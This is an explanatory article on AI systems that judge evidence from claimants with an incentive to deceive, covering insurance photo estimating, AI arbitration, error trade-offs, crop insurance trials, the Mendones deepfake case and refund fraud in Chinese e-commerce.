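# AI assessors of evidence submitted by parties with an incentive to deceive

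## What is an AI assessor of submitted evidence?

An AI assessor of submitted evidence is a computer system that examines photos, receipts, documents or written accounts and decides, or helps a person decide, whether to grant what the sender asks for. Insurers, online marketplaces, employers and arbitration bodies can all use one. The task differs from most image and text recognition because the people who supply the input want a particular answer. A driver who sends an insurer a photo of a damaged car may want the claim approved whether or not it is valid, while a patient who sends an X-ray to a diagnostic program wants an accurate diagnosis.

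Suppose a driver comes back to her parked car and finds a dent in the passenger door. She opens her insurer's app, takes three photos, types that another car must have hit hers while she was shopping, and asks for the cost of the repair. Software identifies the damaged panel, estimates a repair price, and checks the claim against her policy and patterns from earlier frauds. The insurer then pays her, refuses the claim, or sends someone to look at the car.

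The driver is the claimant, the party who submits evidence and gains from a favourable decision. Her photos and her note are the evidence. The assessor decides the claim from that evidence, and can be a program, a claims handler, or a program whose recommendation a claims handler signs. The ground truth is what happened to the door, which the assessor usually cannot observe. The visit to the car is an audit, a costly check that reveals the ground truth with some probability. The $900 is the payment, which gives the claimant a reason to mislead the assessor.

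The photos are good evidence that the door has a dent, weak evidence of when it got there, and almost no evidence of who caused it. The driver may have backed into a post, or the dent may be older than the policy. Even an audit settles only part of this. An inspector can conclude from rust in the dent that it is old, but did not see what happened in the car park.

Audits are also expensive relative to what is at stake. An insurer that spends $150 on a visit to check a $200 claim saves at most $50, even if the claim is false. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), a study of faked photos in civil disputes, reports that the person deciding is usually short of time, has no access to the object, and must infer what happened from pictures and a brief story. Most payments in such settings therefore depend on the submitted evidence alone.

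### Refunds, receipts and an AI arbitrator

Marketplace refunds have the same structure. A buyer sends a photo of rotten fruit or a cracked cup, and the platform decides whether to return the money, often without asking for the goods back. Tan and colleagues cite press reports of customers who allegedly used AI to alter such photos, and of platforms that could not tell whether a photo had been altered this way. An employee claiming expenses photographs a restaurant bill, software reads the date, merchant and amount, and the employer reimburses the meal if it fits company policy.

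Arbitration is a more formal case, in which the parties to a dispute agree to let a neutral private decision-maker settle it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body, launched the AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described this as the first time a major arbitral institution had deployed AI to generate awards. According to the AAA's launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), developers trained the system on the AAA's past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. It handles only two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone, and both parties must opt in.

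The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes how its tool works. Each party submits a position statement, its evidence and its legal authorities. The AI summarises these, and the parties check and correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, but the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. A human arbitrator reviews both, revises the draft where necessary and issues the award. The association's earlier *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* restricts the tool to cases without live witnesses or complex factual issues. This excludes disputes in which somebody has to judge whether a witness is lying, but still allows disputes in which a document is false or missing.

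As of March 2026, the tool had not produced an award, partly because both sides have to consent, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The AAA advertises decisions that are 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but it gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, so they presumably come from testing rather than finished disputes.

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed a statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574*, that forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, had read an earlier draft as barring the AAA's tool from arbitrations in California. It is less clear whether the signed text does so. The AAA maintains that its human arbitrators make every decision, and a court may have to decide whether adopting a machine's draft counts as delegation.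 In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton warned that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal arbitration law.

### False acceptance and false rejection

An assessor can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means accepting a false claim as true or a fake item of evidence as genuine. False rejection means rejecting or flagging an honest claim or a genuine item of evidence.

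Most automated assessors produce something like a suspicion score for each claim and compare it with a threshold. Write S for the score and t for the threshold, and let the assessor flag a claim when S is greater than t. Then:

- false acceptance rate = the probability that S ≤ t, given that the claim is false
- false rejection rate = the probability that S > t, given that the claim is honest

Lowering t makes the assessor stricter, so fewer false claims score below the threshold and more honest ones score above it. Raising t does the reverse. Because both errors are defined by the same threshold, moving it can only reduce one by increasing the other. To reduce both, the assessor needs better evidence, or a better way of reading it, so that its scores separate honest claims from false ones more clearly.

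The right threshold depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, 50 of which are false, and each false claim that gets through costs it $1,000. Wrongly flagging an honest claim also costs the insurer money through staff time, delay and lost business. The figures below are invented to illustrate a general pattern.

| Threshold | False claims paid (of 50) | Honest claims flagged (of 950) | Total cost if a wrong flag costs $50 | Total cost if a wrong flag costs $300 |
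|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 95 | $14,750 | $38,500 |
| Lenient | 25 | 19 | $25,950 | $30,700 |

The strict threshold is better than the lenient one if a wrong flag costs less than about $197. Under the strict threshold, the assessor catches four in five false claims, but false claims are so rare here that 95 of the 135 claims it flags are honest. An insurer that treats a flag as proof of fraud will therefore mostly accuse honest people.

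Real systems can be at one extreme of this trade-off. Tan and colleagues tested four multimodal models, which are general AI models that take images as well as text, on 200 authentic photos of the kind people submit in disputes and on AI-generated counterparts. The models, all released in the second half of 2025, never called an authentic photo fake, but they caught an average of only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the strongest generators. A refund desk that relied on them would have let through almost all fraudulent claims supported by that generator's pictures.

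### Claimants who respond to the rule

So far the scores have come from nowhere in particular. It matters a good deal where the errors originate.

Some errors are random, as when glare hides a dent or a smear of mud looks like one, and a better camera or a better model reduces them. If there is also a fixed population of cheats who lie the same way every year, their claims leave a pattern in the insurer's files that a model can learn. The insurer can then test the model on past claims held back from training and get a reasonable forecast of how it will do on new ones.

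The forecast becomes unreliable when claimants learn something about how the assessor decides and change what they submit. Suppose an insurer finds that 80% of the false claims in its files came with a single close-up photo, against 10% of the honest ones, so it decides to inspect every claim with only one photo. Cheats can easily add a second photo. Once they all learn about the rule and do so, it catches none of them, and the insurer inspects only honest claimants who haven't heard of it.

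The test on the old files was careful, but it measured the rule on claims that people had put together before the rule existed, and the rule then changed the claims people made. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, trace the problem to machine learning's assumption that new cases follow the same distribution as the training data. They connect it with Goodhart's law, a principle from financial policy named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which they state as "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure." In their example, the number of books in a family's home predicts how well the child does at school, so a school might be tempted to count books when deciding admissions. Parents who heard of this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

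The law is too strong if taken literally, because it would make every known rule useless. Books fail as a measure because they are cheap to buy. A measure's reliability depends on its manipulation cost, which is the money, effort or risk it takes for a claimant to make the evidence look better than the truth. If faking a feature of a claim costs more than the claim would pay, a cheat who knows the rule fully still gains nothing by faking it. Hardt and colleagues model this formally as a game in which one player publishes a rule and the other alters the input at a cost, and they look for rules that stay accurate anyway. Not every response to a rule is deceptive. An honest driver who learns that insurers like to see the whole car will take a wider photo, which helps the assessor.

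The insurer could keep its rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues think secrecy is a weak defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Anyone who files many small refund claims gets many decisions to learn from. In arbitration, the AAA offers the Resolution Simulator, a companion product that runs on the AI Arbitrator and gives one party a non-binding forecast of how its case might come out. The AAA presents it as a planning aid, but a party able to run it repeatedly could also test several selections of documents and file whichever did best.

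Past claims are a flawed test even when nobody adapts, because the insurer knows the truth only about claims it investigated. If it paid a false claim without question, the claim is recorded as honest, and a model that would pay it again is scored as correct.

### Inventing, altering, staging and withholding

In the car door example, a claimant who wants money she is not owed could invent a record of something that never existed, such as a generated photo of a dent or a receipt for a repair that no garage carried out. She could also alter a genuine record, by adding a dent to a photo of her intact door or changing a digit on a real invoice. Tan and colleagues point out that current AI models can do both, and can target the exact fact in dispute while keeping the rest of the scene coherent.

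She could also stage a scene and take an unaltered photo of it, for example by hitting the door with a hammer or using a neighbour's dented car of the same model and colour. Finally, she could withhold unfavourable facts. She might photograph a real dent but frame the close-up to leave out the rust, and not mention that a garage quoted for the same repair last year. These methods are easy to combine. For example, sending a genuine photo of an old dent with a made-up story about yesterday involves both withholding and invention.

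The distinction matters because the defences do not cover all four. A detector, a program that estimates whether an image was generated or altered, can help only when the claimant invented or altered an image. The photo of the hammered door was neither generated nor altered, so a detector has nothing to find. A provenance record, signed data attached to a file that states which device or program made it and how anyone edited it, would correctly confirm that the photo is authentic. An audit helps against only some staging. An inspector would notice if the claimant's own car had no dent, but would find the hammer's dent where the photo showed it.

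Judging an item of evidence and judging a claim are different tasks. Genuine photos can support a false claim, and an honest claimant can have a true claim rejected because a detector flags a dark photo they brightened.

A claimant can deceive by withholding evidence, without forging or damaging anything, and everything they send may be true. Only someone who knows what is missing can catch this. In arbitration, that is often the other party, who may hold copies of the same letters and invoices and has a reason to produce them. In a refund claim, the only evidence may be what the customer chose to send, so the platform has to know in advance what else to ask for.

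## How do photos become insurance payments?

The insurer has to decide how much to pay the driver with the dented door, based on three photos and a short note. Companies that sell software for this include CCC, an American supplier of claims systems to insurers and repair shops, and Tractable, a British AI company. Their products differ, but any system that prices damage from photos has to follow roughly the same steps.

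### From photos to an estimate

To get usable photos, an app first guides the driver through a set of views, typically the whole car from several corners and then the damage from near and far. Software can check the photos for blur, glare or missing views and prompt the driver to retake or add photos while still at the car. Some repair shops also use guided photos. Collision Repair Mag, a Canadian trade magazine, describes customers taking them at home and an estimator then reviewing them in about five minutes.

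Next the system identifies the car and its parts. The policy or the vehicle identification number gives the make, model and year, which matter because the same dent costs more to repair on some cars than on others. An image model marks out the parts in each photo, such as the front door, the sill and the mirror. A damage model then finds and grades the damage, for instance as a scratch, a shallow dent or a sharp crease. According to Tractable's *AI solutions for Insurers*, the company has adapted its AI from millions of insurance claims. A model trained on past claims learns what appraisers, the people who price damage for insurers, concluded about similar cars, and it will tend to learn their habitual mistakes too.

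Insurers call a car a total loss when repairing it would cost too much relative to its value. They put 23.1% of claims in this category in 2025, according to CCC's *Crash Course 2026* (2026), a report on the company's industry data. Tractable sells a triage product that sorts new claims into total losses, repairable cars and cash settlements, in which the insurer pays the driver instead of arranging a repair. A source in Carrier Management (2022), a trade publication, called the early split between repairable and unrepairable cars "one of the most effective decisions" affecting what an insurer pays out.

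If the car is repairable, the system writes an estimate line by line. Wood (2026), in *Supporting Appraisers with AI-Powered Estimating*, describes how CCC's product does this. It predicts whether to repair or replace each part, how many hours the work will take, which parts a mechanic must take off and refit, and where to blend new paint into the old. It also follows the insurer's rules on where to buy parts. For the dented door, with invented prices and labour at $70 an hour, the estimate might look like this:

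| Operation | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the dent in the front door | 8 | $560 |
| Remove and refit the handle, mirror and trim | 2 | $140 |
| Repaint the front door | 3.5 | $245 |
| Blend paint into the rear door | 2 | $140 |
| Paint and materials | | $315 |
| **Total** | **15.5** | **$1,400** |

The driver's policy has a $500 deductible, the part of each loss that she bears herself, so she stands to receive $900.

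The largest line depends on whether the door is repaired or replaced. Suppose a new door costs $770 and takes three hours to fit, for a total of $980 including labor, and the other lines stay the same. Repair is then cheaper if it takes fewer than 14 hours. If the damage model had graded the dent as a crease that needs 16 hours, the system would have chosen a new door and the claim would have grown by $420. A photo that makes the dent look deeper than it is can therefore raise the payment, even though the dent is real.

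### Who approves the estimate

An image model can give each of its conclusions a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that should indicate how likely the conclusion is to be right. It might give 0.97 to its conclusion that the door is dented and only 0.60 to its conclusion that the sill below is undamaged. These scores apply only to the model's reading of the photo, so the 0.97 doesn't indicate how likely it is that another car caused the dent.

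The insurer decides what to do with the result. It could automatically approve any estimate under $2,000 in which every score is above 0.9 and no damage lies near an airbag, and send the rest to an appraiser. Under that rule, the driver's claim would go to an appraiser because of the doubtful sill. Wood explains that in CCC's system, an appraiser completes the preliminary estimate unless the insurer's rules allow automatic approval.

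Software also checks estimates written by people. *A New Claims Experience* (Campbell, 2026) describes a CCC product that compares repair shops' estimates with the insurer's rules and shows a reviewer which lines break them and by how many dollars. CCC plans to extend this to estimates by the insurer's own appraisers. Estimates that met every rule would go straight to the customer or the repair shop, and the rest would go to a second reviewer.

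Tractable advertises that its claim review product handles 70% of claims without human involvement, that its estimating product halves the time spent writing estimates, and that triage shortens claims by eight days. None of these figures measures accuracy. A system that approved every claim unread would handle 100% of claims without human involvement. Wood reports that one insurer saw a "sizable jump" in the number of estimates that appraisers approved without changes, which could mean that the estimates were good or that the appraisers had stopped looking closely.

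### How accurate are the estimates?

The obvious way to test an AI estimate is to compare it with the final bill after a repair shop has taken the car apart. No independent body appears to have published such a test. The nearest substitute is data on supplements, the additions a shop requests when it finds more damage or work than the estimate allowed for.

In 2018 Mitchell, a company that sells estimating software, found that supplements, measured as a share of the original estimate, were nearly twice as large after photo estimates as after physical inspections, according to CollisionWeek's *Mitchell Third Quarter 2018 Industry Trends Report Examines Photo Estimating Trends* (2018). People probably wrote most of those photo estimates, so the gap is better evidence about working from photos than about today's models.

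Repairers have a low opinion of AI estimates. In Collision Repair Mag's 2026 *Reader Survey*, 48% of respondents called them often inaccurate, 44% unusable, and 8% generally accurate. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

The magazine's survey had only 40 respondents, all senior people at repair businesses, which earn more when estimates rise. They were nearly as critical of insurers' estimates in general, with 96% saying these need changes and 72% saying they almost always need major ones. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that first estimates often need correcting than that AI is the cause.

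Much of the shortfall comes from damage that photos can't show. The dented door may hide a bent reinforcing beam or a broken window mechanism. On modern cars, even a light knock can also make it necessary to scan the electronics, inspect the airbags and recalibrate the sensors for automatic braking and lane keeping. Enlyte, using Mitchell's data for 2025, puts the average cost of calibration at $688 per estimate that includes it. That is almost half the driver's whole estimate, for work that isn't visible on the paint. Autobody News' *Varying U.S. Car Parc Factors Impacting Auto Claim, Collision Repair Trends* reports that in the last quarter of 2024, more than 57% of calibrations at shops in insurers' repair networks appeared on a supplement rather than the original estimate. Those figures are not limited to photo estimates, so people who inspect the car in person miss this work too.

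Supplements correct only estimates that are too low, because a shop will ask for more money but has little reason to report an estimate that is too high. With a cash settlement, even low estimates may go uncorrected. If the driver takes $900 and leaves the dent unrepaired, no shop looks inside the door, and the insurer never learns whether the estimate was right.

### When, how and whose car

Even a perfect estimate gives only the cost of the repair. The insurer also has to know whether it owes the money, and the $1,400 estimate would be the same if the dent were three years old.

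Even an accurate timestamp shows only when the photo was taken, and a clean dent might be from yesterday or last month. Paint from another car or the height of a scrape can make one cause more likely than another, but seldom proves it. The cause can determine whether the driver's premium rises and whether another driver's insurer should pay.

A licence plate links a car to a policy, but the close-up that shows a dent well usually leaves out the plate, and the wide shot that includes the plate may show the dent as a few dark pixels. The insurer therefore needs a way to establish that both photos show the same car. It can also search its files for the same picture in an earlier claim, but that search would not catch a new photo of a neighbour's car.

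### Insuring crops with farmers' photos

Car insurers rarely find out how photo claims change people's behaviour, because they learn the truth about so few claims. Researchers in northern India were better able to study this, because they could compare farmers' photos with measured harvests.

Sending an inspector to a small, remote farm can cost more than the claim is worth. Many insurers therefore offer index insurance, which pays when a nearby weather station records a set event, such as too much rain. The farmer can't fake the station's readings, but gets no money if the field floods while the station stays dry. Economists call this mismatch basis risk. Picture-based insurance reduces it by paying for damage visible in the farmer's own photos, but this gives the farmer a reason to deceive.

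The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) and its partners, including the insurer HDFC Ergo, introduced such a product in the states of Haryana and Punjab in the winter of 2016/17. *The Role of Asymmetric Information in Multi-Peril Picture-Based Crop Insurance* (Ceballos and Kramer, 2021) describes the procedure. The team offered 750 wheat farmers in 50 villages free cover for one acre each. A farmer enrolled by taking a wide photo of the field, facing north, and then had to take three more each week from the same spot until harvest. The app recorded the location and laid a faint copy of the first photo over the screen so that the farmer could line up distant trees and buildings. The researchers avoided close-ups of damaged plants because farmers could tamper with those more easily.

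At the end of the season, three wheat experts, rather than an AI, looked through each field's photos and estimated the damage. The insurer paid if the estimated damage exceeded 20%. *Picture-based crop insurance* (Ceballos, Kramer and colleagues, 2020) describes automated image processing as research still under way.

A series like this contains much of what the car door photos lacked. Pictures of the field before the damage narrow down when it happened, and the location and landmarks tie the pictures to one field. The experts separately judged how much of the damage came from poor farming.

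*The feasibility of Picture-Based Insurance (PBI)*, a 2019 paper by Ceballos, Kramer and Robles, treats four pictures, about one for each stage of the crop's growth, as enough to assess a loss. Almost two in three of the farmers who had received training took that many or more. This was far short of three a week, partly because of faults in the app. The pictures showed the damage at 71% of severely damaged sites, while the index products identified it at 34% at most. At the other 29%, an honest farmer could have gone unpaid because the damage did not show in the pictures.

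### Did picture cover change what farmers did?

Ceballos and Kramer ran an experiment during the same season to test whether picture cover caused moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because somebody else bears the loss. They also tested whether it led farmers to damage crops on purpose or tamper with their pictures. They randomly assigned half the villages to weather index insurance alone and the other half to the same insurance plus picture cover. Farmers in both groups took photos, but only those with picture cover could be paid for what the photos showed.

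Careless farmers would use less fertiliser or labour and harvest less wheat. If farmers tampered with their pictures, the experts would report more damage without a matching fall in the harvest. The team measured the harvest by cutting sample plots in the fields of 437 farmers, who were given only a day's notice. The experts assessed photos from 467 farmers without knowing who had picture cover.

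Neither yields nor assessed damage differed significantly between the groups. Farmers with picture cover applied one type of fertiliser slightly less often and used slightly more hours of female family labour, but a few such differences are likely to arise by chance when a study compares this many outcomes.

A null result can also come from a test too weak to detect an effect, and this test was more precise for fertiliser than for labour. Farmers with picture cover used 0.8 kg more fertiliser, against an average of 112 kg, with a standard error of 1.4 kg. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 kg less to 3.6 kg more, which rules out a cut of more than about 2%. They used 0.4 fewer days of labour, against an average of 19.9, with a standard error of 1.1, so a cut of up to 12% remains possible.

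The evidence on tampering is more indirect. Ceballos and Kramer looked for it with the same comparison of inputs, damage and yields, which they say would detect fraud or carelessness, though the two are hard to tell apart. Their results make widespread, successful tampering unlikely, but a few farmers could have cheated unnoticed. The farmers were also new to the product, had received it free, and may not all have understood what it covered. Few would have known which pictures led to a payment. Ceballos and Kramer warn that moral hazard may appear as farmers get used to the scheme, and suggest that regular photos may have deterred cheating by making farmers feel watched.

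### Who buys picture cover?

An insurer can also lose money through adverse selection, which occurs when the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy. In July 2017 Ceballos and Kramer tested for this with 100 farmers, chosen from those who had taken part most actively. Each farmer wrote down the most they would pay for each of several insurance products, then scratched a card that revealed one product and a random price. Farmers who had written at least that price for the product had to buy it at that price, and the others could not buy it. Farmers therefore had a reason to write their true maximum, because too low a figure could make them miss a price they were willing to pay, and too high a figure could make them pay more than the cover was worth to them.

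On average, the farmers offered 5.7% of the insured sum for weather cover, 6.7% for picture cover and 8.1% for both. Those with lower yields or more damage did not offer significantly more than the rest. Farmers also did not choose riskier fields to insure. They tended to pick larger fields, and perhaps ones closer to home, which are easier to photograph.

These results are reassuring, but HDFC Ergo's price for the combined cover that winter was 29% of the insured sum, more than any farmer in the test would pay. Adverse selection depends on who buys the insurance, and farmers who would pay the full price might differ from the average farmer in this sample.

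Later trials provide more evidence about demand than about cheating. 3ie, a non-profit that supports impact evaluations, summarises a randomised trial in Haryana that was completed in February 2025. About 22% of eligible farmers agreed to send pictures in exchange for free insurance or cash. Payouts were few and often late. The trial found little or no effect on farmers' use of fertiliser and other inputs, and the summary gives no result on tampering.

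*See It Grow* (Kramer, Cecchi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 191 Kenyan villages, where farmers received three seasons of free insurance before being asked to buy it. More farmers bought picture-based insurance than weather-based insurance, and the additional buyers were people who would have spent less on fertiliser without insurance. The type of contract therefore changed who bought insurance, but the study did not measure false claims.

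The Kenyan scheme also changed who took the photos. Fewer than a third of the farmers owned a smartphone, so one trained farmer in each village photographed the neighbours' fields. This separated the photographer from the person who received the payment, but not completely, because the photographers also marketed insurance and seed to the same neighbours and had reason to keep them happy.

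## How do claimants fake or distort evidence?

The researchers in India told farmers where to stand, which way to face and how often to take a picture. Most claimants decide these things themselves, and they also write the account that goes with the picture. Some use that freedom to deceive, in ways that range from putting a false date on a genuine photo to documenting an accident that never happened.

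### Genuine photos of the wrong thing

A real, unedited photo can still mislead, as the example of the old dent showed. *The White Lie Effect*, a release that the British insurer Admiral published in April 2026, lists a claim for damaged luggage in which the photos came from the internet and showed real damage to somebody else's suitcase.

Another Admiral claimant came closer to forgery by changing the number plate in a photo of a damaged car to claim for it twice. The edit didn't alter the damage, so an appraiser could have priced the repair correctly on both claims and the insurer would still have paid twice for the same damage.

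### Real damage made to look worse

Claimants who exaggerate start from a real loss. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a note by the American law firm Debevoise, pairs photos of minor car damage and minor water damage with versions that AI has made worse. Claimants who do this can truthfully answer most questions about when and where the damage happened, because the incident was real. They gain the difference in price between the real damage and the exaggerated version, such as the $420 between a dent and a crease in the car door.

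Exaggerated losses were the most common fraud that British insurers detected in 2024. Insurance News' *UK industry on offensive as fraud costs climb* puts them at £466 million, about 40% of the total. Many of these claims need no doctored picture. Aviva (2026), a British insurer, reports inflated claims for repairs, injuries, lost earnings and credit hire, in which a driver rents a replacement car on credit and charges it to the other side's insurer.

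Many property policies let the insurer refuse the whole claim if the customer lied on purpose, but according to Debevoise, insurers often pay the undisputed part when their proof of fraud is not definitive. A claimant who expects this risks little by exaggerating a real loss.

### Damage done on purpose

Claimants can also damage an item deliberately. Merchants interviewed for *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) described buyers tearing holes in clothes and breaking mirrors to get refunds. One merchant said a buyer had damaged only one part of a necklace, leaving the rest usable. As with the hammered car door, the photos in such claims are authentic and only the stated cause of the damage is false.

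The equivalent in motor insurance is a staged collision. Aviva describes one that led to claims worth £470,000, which failed in court after video showed that none of the witnesses had been at the scene. Aviva also reports that fraudsters are moving from staged collisions to exaggeration. Cost may be the reason, since inflating a repair bill requires neither a wrecked car nor accomplices.

### Invented scenes and the papers that go with them

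Claimants can use image generators to show damage that does not exist. *Accidents that never happened* (2025), a report by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, describes criminals who use generative AI to produce photos and police reports for car crashes that did not take place. Zhang and colleagues heard about smaller fabrications, including mould on a durian, a crack along the edge of a shoe and a phone case snapped in two.

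Claimants can invent documents as easily as scenes. Debevoise's examples include a restaurant receipt and an identity document. A platform worker told Zhang and colleagues about forged messages in which a merchant appeared to agree to a refund.

A set of documents can be weaker evidence than it seems, because a cheat may have faked them all together. Suppose nearly every real accident produces a photo, a police report and a repair invoice, while each of these accompanies only a fifth of false claims. If cheats had to obtain each item separately, only one false claim in 125 would include all three, so a complete set would be strong evidence that a claim is real. But if a cheat who can generate one item can generate all three at once, one false claim in five would include the complete set. An assessor that treats the items as independent confirmations will badly overrate such a claim.

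Official copies can make a fake document look authentic. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, Heaton, Cleary and Navin relay a scenario from Erica Yew, a Californian judge, in which a county clerk accepts an AI-generated vehicle title and enters it in the official records. Anyone who then asks for a certified copy will receive the fake title with a genuine certification.

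### A fabricated witness in court

Several of these practices occurred together in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a civil case in California. In March 2025 the plaintiffs, who represented themselves, asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Their exhibits included videos in which a witness appeared to testify in their favour.

Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that video exhibits were fake. The legal news site eDiscovery Today (2025) quotes her as observing that the footage looped, the speaker's face lacked expression and the mouth did not match the words. After comparing the speaker with the woman in another exhibit, which seemed to be a real recording, she concluded that two of the videos were deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of a real person).

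Other exhibits had cruder faults. One photo, supposedly from a doorbell camera, showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background, and the judge found that somebody had inserted him. The plaintiffs said that one screenshot of messages came from Instagram and another from Zoom, but Michael Berman, who reproduces much of the order, quotes the judge's finding that both seemed to show the same platform.

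One plaintiff blamed the witness for supplying the fake video. Its metadata, the information stored in a file about how and when it was made, named an iPhone 6 Plus. The judge rejected the explanation because that phone cannot run Apple's AI features. This reasoning alone would not have exposed the fake, because anyone can generate a video with other software, and the judge also suspected that someone had added to the metadata later.

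In September 2025 she dismissed the case with prejudice, which prevents the plaintiffs from bringing it again, but declined to refer them for prosecution. She remained suspicious of four more exhibits and wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. An insurer or a refund desk will rarely give a claim this much attention.

Heaton and colleagues call the case one of the first in which a court detected a deepfake that a party had submitted as authentic. They describe the video as primitive and say anyone with a cheap AI subscription could now make a better one in moments. Cases like this become known because somebody notices the fake, so they are a poor guide to how good undetected fakes are.

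### Refund fraud in Chinese e-commerce

Online marketplaces handle many more claims than courts do and examine each one less closely. Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed account of what claimants do there, based on interviews with 29 people that averaged 48 minutes each. Seventeen had worked for merchants and 13 for platforms, with one person counted in both groups. Most of the interviewees' experience was on Taobao, Pinduoduo and Douyin, three of China's largest shopping platforms.

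These platforms have refund-only policies that let a buyer get the money back and keep the goods. This saves the cost of shipping back cheap or perishable items, but nobody inspects them. According to Zhang and colleagues, merchants bear the losses and cannot opt out.

The interviewees described abuse at every stage of a transaction. Before anything ships, organised groups register many accounts with grey-market phone numbers and collect discounts meant for ordinary shoppers. Some buy a bundle to reach a discount threshold, then get refunds on most of it and keep the rest at the lower price. AI can make the fake accounts more convincing by giving them a human-looking history.

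Buyers submit fabricated photos after opening a dispute. Besides faked mould and cracks, one platform worker reported a photo edited to turn a red product pink so that the buyer could claim it was not as described. A merchant reported that someone had used one altered photo to claim compensation from four shops at once. Each shop would have seen only one complaint, so its own records would not have revealed a pattern.

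Requiring a return does not fully solve the problem, because platforms sometimes refund the buyer before the merchant has seen the goods. Merchants described buyers who sent back counterfeits, or who had the courier bring the parcel back to them once the refund had arrived. If the platform has closed the case by then, the merchant has little chance of recovering the money.

Some buyers also commit fraud in their conversations with merchants. Some threaten a bad review or a complaint to the regulator. Others get a merchant to pay them outside the platform and then claim a second refund through it. Several merchants said they pay because a bad review costs them more than the sale of several items. In those cases a fake photo only has to be good enough for a public review, even if it doesn't convince the merchant.

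Low prices make all this worse. One platform worker said that refund-only requests of up to 20 yuan, roughly $3, are "basically directly approved". Another thought that software should generally not handle refund-only claims alone, so the practice may vary. A fruit seller put the profit on an order at about one yuan. At that margin, a seller needs 19 honest sales of 20 yuan each to make up for one false refund of the same amount, but 20 yuan is far too little to justify an investigation. Another merchant pointed out that buyers whose false claims fail still have the goods.

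These interviews show how fraud works but can't establish how common it is. Zhang and colleagues chose interviewees who had dealt with refund fraud, spoke to no fraudsters and took no measurements of their own. They warn that the findings may not transfer to Western platforms. The interviews could make fraud seem more or less common than it is. Interviewees cannot report fakes that fooled them, and one merchant said that sellers often recognise a fake only after the same thing has happened repeatedly.

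Merchants may also suspect honest buyers. They treated it as a bad sign when a buyer refused to return an item or said they had already thrown it away, but most people throw mouldy fruit away.

### Honest claimants who tidy up

Honest people alter evidence too. Verisk (2026), an American company that sells anti-fraud software to insurers, commissioned surveys of 1,000 US consumers and 300 US claims professionals at manager level or above. Of the consumers, 52% thought it acceptable to adjust a photo's brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, and 41% thought the same of repairing a blurry photo.

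Brightening a dark photo can help an assessor, but using AI to sharpen a blurry one is riskier because the program fills in detail that the camera didn't record. A claimant could send a sharp picture of a scratch whose length and depth were partly estimated by the program, believing she had only made the photo clearer.

The same can happen with words. If the driver with the dented door asks a chatbot to make her note more professional, the chatbot might write that another vehicle reversed into the door, which she did not see and cannot know. If she sends the note without reading it closely, she has made a false statement about the fact that decides who pays.

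*How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* (Hughes, 2026) links the risk of honest claimants committing fraud to the growing number of people who use generative AI to handle their claims. *Axa's Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud* (Hughes, 2026) reports a related worry from Karl Parr, a claims director at the insurer Axa.

Many claimants may not know that altering evidence can count as fraud. In Verisk's survey, 53% of the claims professionals believed that at least half of the policyholders who alter photos or documents don't realise this. They were guessing what policyholders know, but Admiral surveyed the public and found that 27% of respondents were unsure what counts as insurance fraud. Intent matters legally, since the policy terms that Debevoise describes depend on whether a misrepresentation was deliberate. A detector can at best establish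 that somebody altered an image, not why they did it.

### How common is it?

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of claims that rest on faked evidence. The figures in circulation measure something else.

Aviva found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraud in the same year, 71% more than in 2024. The Association of British Insurers counted over 98,400 cases of detected fraud across the industry in 2024, worth £1.16 billion. The number of cases rose 12% from the year before but their total value rose only 2%, so the average case was smaller.

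Some accounts attribute insurance fraud figures entirely to AI. Honest John, a British motoring site, does so in the headline of its article *AI-doctored images behind 71% surge in fraudulent insurance claims* (2026). The OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, attributes Aviva's entire fraud total to fraudsters using AI tools.

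The insurer Admiral linked the rise it reported to exaggeration and to its own better detection, and named AI as a contributor without giving a number. Of the five recent examples it lists of doctored or borrowed images, two were made in Photoshop and only one, of a designer watch, explicitly involved AI. Aviva, another insurer, reports that AI-generated images are becoming more frequent, but also gives no number.

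Aviva's total is also hard to compare with earlier years because it includes, for the first time, Direct Line, an insurer Aviva bought in July 2025. Araullo's *Aviva flags sharp rise in fraudulent insurance claims* reports 12,700 claims worth £127 million for 2024, with another 14,600 still under investigation. The apparent 83% increase in value therefore combines the effect of that purchase with any growth in fraud.

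Detected fraud is a poor measure of true fraud even within one company, because it is the product of several quantities:

detected false claims = claims received × share that are false × share of false claims caught

If Admiral's detection rate had risen from 35% to 60% while the number and size of false claims stayed the same, detected fraud would have risen by 71%. A 71% increase in false claims with no change in the detection rate would have had the same effect. The published total therefore doesn't show whether fraud increased or detection improved. It probably includes some honest claims that the insurer wrongly suspected, and it leaves out every fake that worked, so fewer AI fakes will appear in it as they become more convincing.

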